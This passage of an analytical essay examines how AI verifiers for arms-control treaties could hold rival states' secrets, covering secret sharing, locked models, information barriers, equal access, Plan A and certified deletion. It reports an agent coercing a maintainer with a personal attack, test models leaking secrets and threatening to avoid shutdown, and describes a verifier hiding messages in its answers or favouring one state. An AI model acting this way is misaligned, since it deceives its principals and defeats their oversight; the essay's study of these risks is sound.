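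Outside the laboratory, at least one autonomous agent has tried to use information to coerce someone. After a volunteer maintainer of a public software project rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### Several rivals over many inspections

In tests, models can leak secrets, use them as threats and bend verdicts, but this is not good evidence that any model has a lasting aim to gain power through what it knows. The goals that models wrote down changed with the scenario: avoiding shutdown in one, protecting a way of behaving they approved of in another, and warning investors in a third. A model with a lasting aim would pursue it across different settings and might behave perfectly for months to earn wider access. A test that ends after one task cannot detect such behavior.

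No published experiment seems to have given one model the secrets of several rivals over a long series of inspections. The users in Gupta and colleagues' study cooperate, and the researchers say they did not test conflicting aims or leaks from one task into a later one. They cite earlier work in which violations became more common as a model with a lasting memory completed more tasks. *Loose Lips* (2026) studies how information spreads in conversations between agents. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) notes that even recent tests of agents in live settings cover a single task at a time.

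Researchers could build the missing experiment from three fictional states and a model that inspects each of them every quarter for five years. Some secrets would matter only in combination, like A's corrupted cluster and B's planted code. In half of the runs the model would keep its memory between inspections, and in the other half the researchers would erase it. They could then measure:

- how often something in one state's files changes what the model tells another state;
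- how far its choice and timing of findings depart from the agreed rules, and whether the departures keep favouring the same state;
- whether it asks for more data, a longer memory or more discretion as its knowledge grows;
- whether these patterns persist when the researchers swap the states' names or tell the model that the parties may replace it.

Small effects would take many runs to detect. If a model without memory asked for wider powers in 5% of runs and one with memory did so in 15%, the researchers would need about 140 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 60 inspections per run, that makes 16,800 inspections. The researchers would also have to make five years of invented state secrets convincing enough that the model did not realise it was in a test.

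## Dividing the data among custodians, or giving it to every party

How a model behaves when it holds several rivals' secrets would matter much less if nothing had to hold them all. On one view, the information advantage is only a design flaw that engineers can remove. A treaty needs answers to particular questions, and since the early 1980s cryptographers have known ways to calculate answers from data that nobody can read. The opposite remedy is to let every party read the data, so that the verifier knows nothing they don't.

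### Adding up numbers that nobody can read

Secret sharing splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing until somebody has enough of them. Suppose three states agree to own no more than 1.2 million AI chips between them. State A has 450,000, B has 380,000 and C has 270,000, and none of them wants the others to know its figure. Counting in thousands, A picks two random numbers between 0 and 9,999, then works out a third so that the three add up to a number ending in 0450. It gives one of these numbers to each of three custodians. B and C do the same with their figures.

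| | Custodian 1 | Custodian 2 | Custodian 3 | Last four digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's pieces | 7,312 | 4,905 | 8,233 | 0450 |
| B's pieces | 1,846 | 6,027 | 2,507 | 0380 |
| C's pieces | 5,590 | 3,118 | 1,562 | 0270 |
| Last four digits of the sum | 4,748 | 4,050 | 2,302 | 1100 |

Each custodian adds up its column and publishes only the total. The three totals combine to give 1,100, so the states own 1.1 million chips and are within the limit. Custodian 1 has seen only the number 7,312 from A, and it was equally likely to see that number however many chips A owns. Two custodians who compare their pieces still learn nothing about A's stock, because the third piece could be any number.

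The three custodians could read everything if they worked together, so the method depends on at least one of them refusing. If a spy has a 10% chance of getting into any one custodian's computers, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting into all three is 0.1%. But if the custodians run the same software, a single flaw could let the spy into all three, which could push the chance back up towards 10%.

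Multi-party computation extends the idea to more complicated calculations, such as checking whether one hidden number is larger than another. Two parties can do this without custodians. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe two companies that want to know how many age groups they both sell to, without revealing which ones. Each writes its age groups as a row of ones and zeros. One company turns the calculation into a circuit of simple logical steps and encrypts every step. The other obtains the keys that match its own row, by a method that hides which keys it took, and works through the circuit without being able to read the intermediate results. They decrypt only the final count. Two states could use the same method to count the chip serial numbers that appear in both their inventories.

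The answer can still reveal a secret. A and B could subtract their own figures from the total of 1,100 and find that C has 270. No encryption prevents this. Publishing only "within the limit" would be safer, since A and B would then learn only that C has at most 370.

The calculation also doesn't show that anybody entered a true figure. A could type 350 instead of 450. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about trusted computing in general: it can certify which program produced an answer and which source the data came from, but not that the source was right. States would need something else to tie the figures to real chips, such as the hashed logs that the chips produce.

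The most serious limit is that somebody must write the question as an exact calculation. This is easy for "How many chips do the three states own?" but not for "Is anyone in B's government planning to break the treaty?", which is the kind of question states would want an AI verifier to answer.

### A language model as the trusted third party

Shumailov and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, propose using a language model to answer questions like these. The parties agree in advance on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In the simplest example, two millionaires want to know who is richer. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second".

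Cryptography already solves the millionaires' problem, so the proposal is more useful when the inputs are messy. A regulator might want to know whether a business stores its customers' data unsafely, while the business wants to protect its trade secrets. The model examines the business's code and database, and can reply only "yes" or "no". Rival research groups could submit descriptions of their unpublished projects and learn whether the projects overlap.

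The surrounding hardware and software must ensure that the agreed model runs, that data flow only along the agreed routes, and that the model keeps nothing afterwards. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building the model into a chip, comparing X-ray images of the chip with its blueprints, and enclosing the chip in metal to block radio signals. They think a version based on trusted execution environments would be possible today, though inefficient and often impractical.

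They admit that its guarantees are "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography. A cryptographic proof rests on well-studied mathematical problems, while privacy and correctness here rest on assumptions about how a model and its surroundings behave. A question in ordinary language may not even have a meaning exact enough to prove anything about.

Their own test shows how far a model can fall short. They generated a thousand random graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, and coloured the points. They then asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to check that connected points always had different colours. It was right 35% of the time. Of the colourings it accepted, 83% were valid, but it accepted only 14% of all the valid ones. A treaty verifier with that record would fail to clear about six out of seven compliant states.

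Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model from 2024, and current models would presumably do much better. The model was also better at writing a program to check the colouring than at checking the colouring itself. Shumailov and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, so that a model writes the program, which is then run using cryptography. Under a treaty, every party could inspect the program before it ran on any data. But this would work only for questions that a program can answer.

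Attestation works best if everyone can examine the model and the software around it, which favours a model with public weights. But a state with its own copy of the model could test thousands of wordings of a document until it found one that made the model overlook a violation.

With secret sharing, no custodian in the chip example ever reads A's figure. The locked model reads everything the parties submit and can combine it, so it has the full information advantage until the task ends. The enclosure protects A's files from B and the operator, but not from the model inside it.

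In principle, custodians could run the model itself by multi-party computation, so that none of them could read the files. Shumailov and colleagues consider cryptography infeasible at present for large tasks of this kind. Encryption also would not make the model impartial. If training had biased the model towards B, the encrypted version would have the same bias, and nobody could inspect the intermediate steps to see why.

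### Hiding the measurement and showing the result

Nuclear inspectors faced a simpler version of this problem decades before language models. An inspector wants to know whether a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the radiation that would prove it also reveals how the warhead is built. Engineers therefore designed information barriers. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) defines these as technology and procedures that prevent the release of the host's secrets during an inspection while helping the inspector assess the host's declarations.

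In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began developing a simple and fairly cheap barrier for checking sealed containers, according to Mykkeltveit (2012). They agreed on a design and each built a prototype. Hoibraten (2011) describes a gamma-ray detector connected to a box that showed a green light if fissile material was present and a red light if not. Their exercise used cobalt-60 in place of the fissile material.

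The host must be sure that the box leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that its green light is accurate. *Information barriers and authentication* notes that the inspector's requirement is often called the "authentication problem". A host who builds the box could make the light turn green for an empty container, while an inspector who builds it could secretly record the measurement. The UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* therefore calls for equipment that both sides have approved as incapable of acquiring sensitive information.

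Tolk, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists ways of getting there. Each side can buy parts anonymously, so that an enemy has no chance to tamper with them, and compare them under X-rays with a trusted copy. The inspector can also pick boxes at random and take them apart in its own laboratory. Suppose the host supplies 20 boxes and has tampered with two. The inspector chooses one at random for the real measurement and five others to dissect. The chance that the inspector uses a tampered box and fails to find the other one is

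(2/20) × (14/19), or about 7%.

The chance that the inspector finds at least one tampered box among the five is about 45%. This sort of check has to happen before a box measures a real warhead, because afterward the box may contain the warhead's secrets and the host won't let it leave.

Performance tests help less because, as Tolk warns, they will not find a "hidden switch" that makes equipment behave correctly in tests and give altered results in real use. This is the hardware equivalent of the backdoor that worries Shulman. Tolk proposes keeping the whole system simple and its source code open to inspection. That is realistic for a radiation detector with one job, but not for a large language model, whose weights nobody can inspect in the same way.

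*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) warns that, even for nuclear equipment, information barriers are particularly likely to become security theatre, measures that make people feel safer without making them safer.

### How much one word can reveal

Restricting the output to "valid" or "invalid" doesn't always protect the secret. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, state what a perfect barrier would have to achieve:

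p(X | Y) = p(X).

X is the host's secret and Y is what the inspector sees. The equation means that seeing Y does not change the inspector's beliefs about X. This is possible only if the secret is unrelated to the result, but usually both are facts about the same object.

Reinhardt and colleagues measured the leak in a simulated inspection. A genuine item contained a known amount of caesium-137 and one other radioactive material, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wanted to hide which one. The secret was at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both replies are equally likely. The barrier displayed "valid" if the radiation count fell within a permitted range. The display could leak nearly 0.8 bits when the range was wide, but it leaked very little when the range was narrow and still gave the inspector useful evidence. They caution that the narrow setting would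 not suit every detector.

These figures assume the worst about what the inspector already knows. For example, an inspector might know that the container holds either a genuine item with yttrium or a fake with cobalt. A result of "valid" would then also reveal that the hidden material is yttrium.

Rival states know a lot about each other, so an AI verifier would have the same problem. Suppose a treaty caps each state at 500,000 chips. State A's satellites and spies have found 420,000 of state B's chips, and A knows that B's secret military laboratory has either 100,000 more or none. If the verifier reports that B is within the cap, A learns that the laboratory has none. The verifier has answered only the agreed question, and it may not know what A could work out from the answer.

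Strict limits on output cap how much a verifier can leak. A verifier that answers "yes" or "no" once a day for ten years sends at most about 3,650 bits, or roughly 456 characters of text at 8 bits each. It would normally send much less. If it reported a violation on only 1% of days, its answers could carry about 0.08 bits a day, or 295 bits over the ten years.

But some valuable secrets are very small. 43 bits are enough to identify any ten-metre square on the Earth's surface. A verifier that had agreed on a code with B could therefore send B the location of A's hidden command bunker in about six weeks of daily answers. It would have to report violations on about half the days, and everybody would notice. Sending the same message while reporting violations on only 1% of days would take about a year and a half.

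Capping the number of bits the verifier can output does not limit its influence in the same way. A single bit is enough to do damage if the verifier falsely reports, on the eve of a war, that B has broken the treaty. The "concern" label in the earlier example also carried no more than one bit per report, and it doubled the chance that A would act. Output limits mainly protect the parties from each other. The verifier still knows everything it has read and still chooses the answer, and a one-word answer gives the parties very little to check it with.

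### Several verifiers with a few files each

Another form of compartmentalization lets AI systems read the files but gives each system only some of them. One verifier with access to ten states' files can read both sides' files for all 45 pairs of states. Two verifiers with five states each would cover 20 pairs between them, and five verifiers with two states each would cover only five. With a separate verifier for every state, no pair would be covered.

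That would be enough for promises each state can keep or break alone, such as a cap on its own chips, but not for violations that show up only when somebody compares files. Suppose A's records show 60,000 chips shipped to B, and B's show 40,000 received. Each set of records looks normal by itself, so nobody would notice the missing 20,000 chips without comparing the two.

For shipments, the treaty could require each verifier to report its figures to a central program, which would see the totals but none of the files behind them. This works because the drafters knew which figures to ask for. Suppose instead that A and B are secretly conducting a forbidden training run together, half in each country. A's engineers call it "the spring project" and B's call it "the partner trial". Neither verifier has a reason to pass on the name, so the central program never learns of the project. Letting the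 central program ask the verifiers any follow-up question would give it a better chance of finding the project, but with enough questions it could also reconstruct most of the files and regain the information advantage that dividing the data was supposed to remove.

Whoever assembles the results can also influence the parties. If ten verifiers each report a probability that their state is cheating, somebody decides which probabilities count as a finding. The parties could avoid this by having every verifier report directly to all of them, at least where no comparison is needed.

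The verifiers might also not be fully independent. Running ten copies of one model would be cheap, but the copies would share any flaw in their training. If that training had produced a preference for B, the copy with B's files would give B the benefit of the doubt, while the nine with B's rivals' files would be strict. They could do this without exchanging messages, so someone checking a log of their communications would find nothing wrong.

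Shared flaws also weaken voting. Suppose three verifiers examine the same evidence, each is wrong 5% of the time, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% of the time.

If the copies always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single verifier. Real copies would probably fall in between. In Lynch and colleagues' test of AI judges, two Claude models usually gave the same false answer, while models from other developers rarely did. Using models from different developers should therefore help, especially if the developers are in rival countries. But models trained on much of the same text may still share some mistakes.

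### Giving everyone the data

Under equal access, every party has the same data as the verifier, so by definition the verifier has no information advantage from those data. It cannot benefit from hiding a finding or reporting it late, because any party could have found it already.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its monitoring network comes close to giving every party the data. More than 300 stations around the world monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves, or test the air for radioactive material. They send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which makes the raw data and its analysis available to member states. The treaty leaves it to the states, not the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. If the centre left a suspicious tremor out of its bulletin, seismologists in dozens of countries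 could find it in the raw data.

Equal access depends on somebody supplying the data. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, and several Russian monitoring stations then stopped transmitting. The centre had no readings from those stations to share, but every member could see that they had stopped, so the gap gave the centre no advantage over the members.

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, applies the same idea to photographs. Its members can fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory at short notice. The observing state and the observed state both receive the pictures, and any other member can buy copies. The treaty limits the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck but coarser than the best spy satellites can achieve.

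This mattered most to members without their own satellites. The United States, which had excellent ones, left the treaty in November 2020. It complained that Russia had restricted flights over some areas and was using the pictures to help plan strikes on American and European infrastructure. Russia left in December 2021. The disputes show that states can object to sharing even fairly coarse pictures on equal terms, because a rival may make better or more dangerous use of them.

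States also differ in how well they can interpret what they receive. A state with few seismologists relies on the Vienna centre's bulletins even though it has the raw data. If ten states received ten million documents each, a state without a capable AI of its own would have to trust someone else's summary. Equal access would still help it, since it could compare summaries from several rivals.

### Plan A

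In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed something close to equal access for AI research. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. Under the plan, the United States and China would locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both could audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote a small part of the plan.

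The plan's supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, recommends publishing nearly all research at the leading AI projects, including code, algorithms and experiments. Anyone could pay an AI to search the internal records and write a report that everyone could read. Even under this plan, model weights, some training data and a few other sensitive items would stay in a separate database that software would use but no human could view directly.

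The supplement compares this with two more secretive arrangements and gives what it calls very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak out.

| Arrangement | Who learns about the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site; outsiders get edited reports | About 47% |
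| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send messages out | About 14% |

Under the strictest arrangement, so little information would leave the site that outsiders could not oversee what happened there. The supplement says this means "handing off trust" to the auditors inside. A verifier with a one-word output has the same weakness.

Even total transparency would cap outgoing data at roughly one megabyte per second to protect model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so stealing it would use the entire connection for 23 days, and there would be a public copy of everything that left. A bunker's location, at 43 bits, would get out in a few millionths of a second. The cap can therefore protect very large secrets, but not most military and diplomatic secrets, which are small.

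The supplement's main argument for publication is that it would improve decisions. Governments now depend on technical advice from employees of the companies they want to regulate, and limited access would leave them dependent on a small group of auditors. A cheater might fool those auditors but could hardly predict every analysis outsiders might run on public records. If a company trained a secret loyalty into its model, there would be records of it that anyone could examine.

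Some of this fits the experience of a METR evaluator who defends the idea on the blog Planned Obsolescence. To report on risks at AI companies, METR had to justify every piece of information it wanted to publish, which left little room to discover anything it had not thought to ask about. For months, only a handful of its staff could discuss what the companies had said. One employee who worked inside a company spent three weeks hiding his reactions from his own manager to avoid giving anything away. If researchers could look at the records, they could check a company's conduct without drafting perfect questions in advance.

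### The critics of Plan A

The METR evaluator nevertheless expects governments to settle for more limited transparency, based on outside auditors. Total transparency would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and give away much of the American lead over China. The supplement itself predicts that leading companies and much of the US government would oppose it.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks this objection is fatal. China might sign because it would get American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would refuse for the same reason. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Monitoring can show whether a state is keeping an agreement but can't make the agreement worth having. Friedman adds that each side would still have to trust the other not to use inspections to collect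 intelligence.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that it would let the two governments see everything without giving them a way to decide what to ban. In the plan's story, the American president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until they reach a compromise. One of the plan's authors replied that they had considered adding more structure and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that even the loose version would be better than no agreement. The critic answered that governments would be reluctant to sign an agreement that gave a rival so much power over their economy without rules for settling disputes.

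The same critique argues that equal access could still give the two governments an enormous information advantage over everyone else. To audit each other, they would need physical access to most of the world's AI use, including what ordinary people and businesses type into it. By the critic's count, full privacy would cover only about a millionth of the computing power that the plan would eventually permit. Plan A's author replied that most alternatives would make surveillance worse, that only a ban on large-scale AI research could plausibly be less of a threat, and that the plan could also work with a much larger private share. Another commenter doubted that governments with this access would choose the more private version.

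Publishing an algorithm also can't be undone. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the project's announcement, argued that uncertainty about AI policy favours plans that people can later amend. Another commenter pointed out that new techniques might make existing models with public weights dangerous. The supplement accepts leaks to secret projects in exchange for better public oversight, and proposes limiting the damage by slowing the discovery of new algorithms.

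Even perfect information might not lead to action. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* observes that in Plan A's own disaster scenarios, the monitoring works but officials explain the evidence away. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that its authors put the chance of Plan A or something similar happening at 5% to 20%.

### Secrets that lose their value when shared

Under Plan A, states would publish their AI research, which they are unlikely to accept, but not their war plans or negotiating limits. Some secrets are valuable only while a rival doesn't know them. A missile submarine deters an attack because nobody else can find it. If A and B told each other where all their submarines were, they would have equal information, but each would have to fear that the other could destroy its submarines first.

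Equal access also harms some states more than others. A state with better algorithms or better-hidden forces gives up more than it receives, and a weak state may fear that its rivals will attack once they know how weak it is. Each additional state with access could also leak the secrets. If a secret goes to nine other states and each has a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

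States can sometimes avoid this choice by agreeing to a rule that can be checked with fewer secrets. The transparency supplement notes that a ban on all large-scale AI research could be verified through declarations of computing power and physical inspections, without access to anyone's algorithms. Such a ban is easier to verify than a rule that allows some research under conditions, but it requires states to give up far more research.

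For narrower agreements, states could publish sensor readings that reveal little about the states themselves, as they do under the test-ban treaty, and use secret sharing for figures such as chip counts. Staff messages and military plans are too sensitive to publish and too varied for a fixed calculation to check. If a treaty depends on what they contain, some person or machine has to read them.

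## Deleting the data after each inspection

After each inspection, the parties might require the verifier to delete the staff messages and war plans it has read, as Forethought's auditor is meant to do. A verifier that kept nothing would start every inspection with no information advantage, and nobody could steal secrets from earlier inspections from it. But the parties would need to know what to erase and how to confirm the deletion, and they would lose some ability to catch cheating.

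### The case for machines that forget

Harack points out that programmers can write code that deletes the data it inspects, while no human inspector can promise to forget what they saw. He thinks this property could also help sell AI services abroad, because a seller could prove to foreign customers that it cannot keep their data.

People disclose more to a listener who will forget. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor who needs an investor. The investor won't pay for an idea he hasn't seen, but once he has seen it he can use it without paying. In the paper's scheme, each sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, where the inventor's agent explains the idea. If the agents agree on a price, the system releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise it deletes the whole session. With secure hardware and competent agents, the inventor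 does best by revealing everything.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) applies this idea to war. Two generals could inspect every weapon at each other's bases, negotiate a settlement based on who would win, and then forget what they had seen. No general would agree to this today, because the other would remember what he saw and could use it to plan an attack.

Forgetting can also benefit the party that forgets. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a shopkeeper offers the same product to the same customer on two days. The customer's valuation is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, he will raise the price if the customer bought, so a customer who would otherwise buy may hold back. He ends up charging 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not, and earns 0.45 in total on average. If he cannot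 remember, he charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 in total on average. Like this customer, a state facing yearly inspections has less reason to hold files back this year if the verifier cannot use them against it next year.

Deleting the data also limits what a thief can take. Suppose a verifier inspects ten states one after another, spends five days on each, and erases everything before moving on. A spy who broke in for a single day would find at most one state's current files, instead of ten years of files from all ten. The verifier would never hold two states' files at once, so it could not connect A's corrupted cluster with B's planted code. Like separate verifiers, it would also miss violations that show up only when different states' files are compared.

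### Where a secret can stay

Erasing the files is the simplest part. During an inspection, the verifier also holds passages from the files and intermediate results in its memory, and the surrounding software may write logs, crash reports and backups. *Intentional Forgetting* (2021) recommends tracing where data go and checking at each step whether the system moved or copied them, because every copy needs its own deletion.

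The verifier may also keep what it has learned from the files, such as a summary of B's chip programme or a baseline for B's normal electricity use. These can be as sensitive as the files. If developers train the model on what it reads, some of that information will end up in its weights.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) describes running a language model as a stateless function, so that using it leaves no trace in its weights. Every task starts from the same weights, and the parties can confirm this by comparing a hash of the weights before and after. But logs and backups can still hold the data. Many AI agents also have a separate memory, which became a new way for secrets to leak in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

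If the verifier can read its earlier reports, it could also use them as memory by hiding messages in them. A choice between two equally suitable words carries one bit, so 43 such choices could record the location of A's command bunker. A one-word verdict leaves much less room for this than a long report does.

Removing information from weights is unreliable. Training spreads each fact across a huge number of small adjustments, and nobody can pick out the ones that store B's war plans. "Unlearning" methods mostly train the model to stop producing the information, which may still be in the weights. Researchers have often recovered supposedly unlearned facts by rewording their questions or by briefly retraining the model on related material. The dependable method is to restore a copy of the weights saved before the model saw the data, but this also discards everything the model has learned since.

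A verifier that never trains on secrets avoids this problem but cannot improve with experience. If B finds a way to disguise a forbidden training run, the same trick may work every quarter until someone discovers it by other means and updates the system.

### Proving that nothing remains

No message can prove that every copy of an ordinary file is gone, because a machine that has secretly kept one can still report that it has deleted everything. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) compare encrypted data to papers in a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key proves that he can no longer read the papers, but returning an encrypted file proves nothing, because he could have kept a copy as good as the original.

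Sometimes a narrower claim can be proved, that a particular device no longer holds the data. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a method for small devices such as sensors. A checker sends enough random data to fill the device's entire writable memory, and the device has to send all of it back. The device has no spare room, so it has to overwrite its old data to pass. If it kept 20 bits of old data, it would have to guess 20 random bits, with about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

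The proof assumes that the checker knows the exact size of the memory, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. An operator who had soldered in an extra memory chip would pass and still have the data. An operator who had copied the files to another building the day before would also pass, because the test shows only what the device holds now.

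A device with outside help could pass the random data to an accomplice and let it answer. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues address this by having the verifier request randomly chosen blocks of the data and time each reply. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond of the request must have come from within 150 metres. This works well against a distant accomplice, but a data centre may have thousands of other computers within that range.

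*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar test for AI hardware. It estimates that filling the fast memory of a group of AI servers with random data would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. A verifier that works once a quarter would easily have time for this. However, the draft's author knows of no demonstration that timing can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's, so the checkers might have to disconnect the machines. It is also an open question whether drives have spare capacity that this method cannot overwrite.

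Testing a random sample is faster but can miss small secrets. Suppose a machine with a terabyte of memory keeps back one megabyte, enough for about a million characters of text. The megabyte is a millionth of the machine's memory, so 1,000 random checks would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

### Deletion with quantum states

Quantum physics can get around the copying problem because nobody can in general copy an unknown quantum state. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender encodes each random bit in a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, using one of two methods. Measuring the qubit by the same method reveals the bit, while measuring it by the other gives a random result and destroys the encoded bit.

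The first method is for bits that conceal the message, and the second is for check bits. The holder doesn't know which qubits hold which kind of bit. To delete the message, the holder measures every qubit by the second method and sends back the results. This destroys the bits needed to recover the message, and the sender can compare the results for the check qubits with the original values. A holder who instead measured every qubit by the first method, hoping to read the message later, would have to guess the check bits. The chance of guessing 20 check bits correctly is again about one in a million.

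The proof of deletion works only if the holder hasn't yet received the key. Broadbent and Islam note that a holder with both the key and the qubits could read the message and still produce convincing proof of deletion. An AI verifier has to read the files, so this method cannot prove that it has deleted what it read.

Certified deletion might eventually help with encrypted data that the verifier processes without reading. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory how to add it to several kinds of encryption, including one that allows calculations on encrypted data. Earlier schemes with comparable guarantees needed many qubits for each bit of data, and the number grew with the level of security. At 128 qubits per bit, a one-megabyte log would need about a billion qubits. The paper's best method needs only slightly more than one qubit per bit for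 long messages, or a little over eight million for the same log. But running a large language model on encrypted data is still impractical, and no existing device could store a log that size in qubits for years.

### How far attestation can be trusted

Attestation can show that a machine is running a program that deletes data, though it doesn't prove that the data are gone. It is already in commercial use. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell AI chips support it, and Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which Hopper chips lost no more than 7% of their performance when running models in the chips' protected mode. Allen and colleagues report that trusted hardware helps assemble nearly half of the blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network.

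These protections are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers showed that inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory could defeat the protections of widely used Intel and AMD processors. In some attacks, they obtained the secret keys that the machine uses to sign attestations. Anyone with those keys can produce a valid attestation for software that is not sealed, and the researchers showed that this could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. The manufacturers generally say their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. A state that hosted a verifier could have months alone with the hardware unless the other parties guarded it.

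*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends that two rivals each bring their own computers to a sealed room in the inspected state's data centre. Both sides' machines would check the same records, and no result would leave the room until the machines agreed. The paper recommends giving up on chips that both sides would trust, because a manufacturer can plant flaws that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

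This arrangement also makes deletion easier to ensure. B's files never leave B's building, so A doesn't have to prove to B that it has erased them. B can keep A's computers there permanently or crush them in front of A's inspectors. But a verifier that compares A's files with B's needs both sets in one place, so one state would have to send its secrets to its rival's building or to neutral ground.

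If states negotiate through AI agents, those agents must also respond sensibly to attestation. Bottazzi and Park asked ten language models to sell an invention and had another model score how much each revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the seller's AI learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| They were not secure | 0.30 |
| They were secure, with no evidence | 0.45 |
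| They were secure, and attestation succeeded | 0.47 |
| They were secure, but attestation failed | 0.09 |

Every model revealed less when attestation failed. When it succeeded, the models' responses varied widely. Compared with an unsupported claim of security, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose by 0.40, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. On average, the unsupported claim raised disclosure by nearly half, and proof added very little. An operator might therefore get such agents to disclose information freely just by claiming to delete everything. The experiment simulated the attestation, so results might differ in real deployments, and newer models might do better.

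### What a wiped verifier misses

Suppose the treaty forbids B from moving any of its 500,000 declared chips to secret sites. Each quarter B diverts 10,000 of them, or 2% of the original stock. The verifier's count is too imprecise to detect a loss of less than 5% of the chips. The verifier tells the other parties only whether B has passed, then erases everything. B alters its older records so that each quarter appears to start with the number of chips left at the end of the previous one.

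| End of quarter | Chips left | Missing since the last inspection | Missing since the first count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490,000 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 3 | 470,000 | 2.1% | 6% |
| 8 | 420,000 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 12 | 380,000 | 2.6% | 24% |

The wiped verifier never sees a loss of 5%, so B passes every inspection. A verifier that remembered the first count would catch B in the third quarter. If nobody acted, it would see 120,000 chips missing after three years.

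The verifier needs to keep only the original number of chips to catch this, which takes about 19 bits. The parties could let it store that number and delete the rest, but they would have to know in advance which numbers would matter. If B were slowly assembling a forbidden research team, the evidence might be a few transfers each quarter, scattered through thousands of staff messages, and no one would have thought to keep a running total.

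Old records also become more useful as software improves. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out that if records are kept, a cheater has to fool future software as well as today's. Suppose the current verifier has a 30% chance of spotting a violation, and a better version three years later would have a 50% chance of spotting it in the same records. If the chances are independent, keeping the records raises the chance of ever catching the violation from 30% to 65%.

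An innocent party may need the records too. If the verifier reports that B has broken the treaty and then deletes its evidence, B cannot show where the verifier went wrong. B still has its own files, but A may suspect that B changed them after the accusation. Deletion also makes the verifier harder to audit. To check whether it has been harsher on B than on A, an auditor has to compare what it found in each state's files with what it reported.

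### The UN's Iraqi archive

In June 2007 the UN Security Council closed UNMOVIC, the body that had replaced UNSCOM in Iraq. The two bodies had collected 16 years of records, including details of how Iraq made chemical and biological weapons, the names of foreign suppliers, and intelligence that governments had shared in confidence.

The Council did not have these records destroyed, so the information still existed after the inspectorate had closed and the government it concerned had fallen. The Council asked the Secretary-General to keep the sensitive records under strict control, and they went into the UN's archives. UNMOVIC also published a history of Iraq's weapons programmes, more than a thousand pages long, that left out the most dangerous technical details.

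The archive was worth keeping because it was the fullest record of how inspectors had uncovered a hidden weapons programme, and future inspectors could learn from it. Saddam Hussein's government, which would have had the most reason to object, was gone. Under a treaty between rival states, objections would be much stronger, but some members would also want to keep evidence against the others. The parties would do better to agree on a deletion date before they sign, when none of them knows whose secrets will be most damaging.

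UNMOVIC's staff also did not know everything they had. While packing up in August 2007, they found small containers in their New York offices that an old inventory listed as phosgene, a poisonous gas. The containers had apparently been there for about ten years. An AI verifier's operator could similarly overlook an old backup drive and certify in good faith that no data remained.

### Receipts and sealed logs

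*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one compromise, in which the inspected party keeps its own records and the verifier keeps only hashes of them. If the inspected party cannot produce matching records in a dispute, it fails the check.

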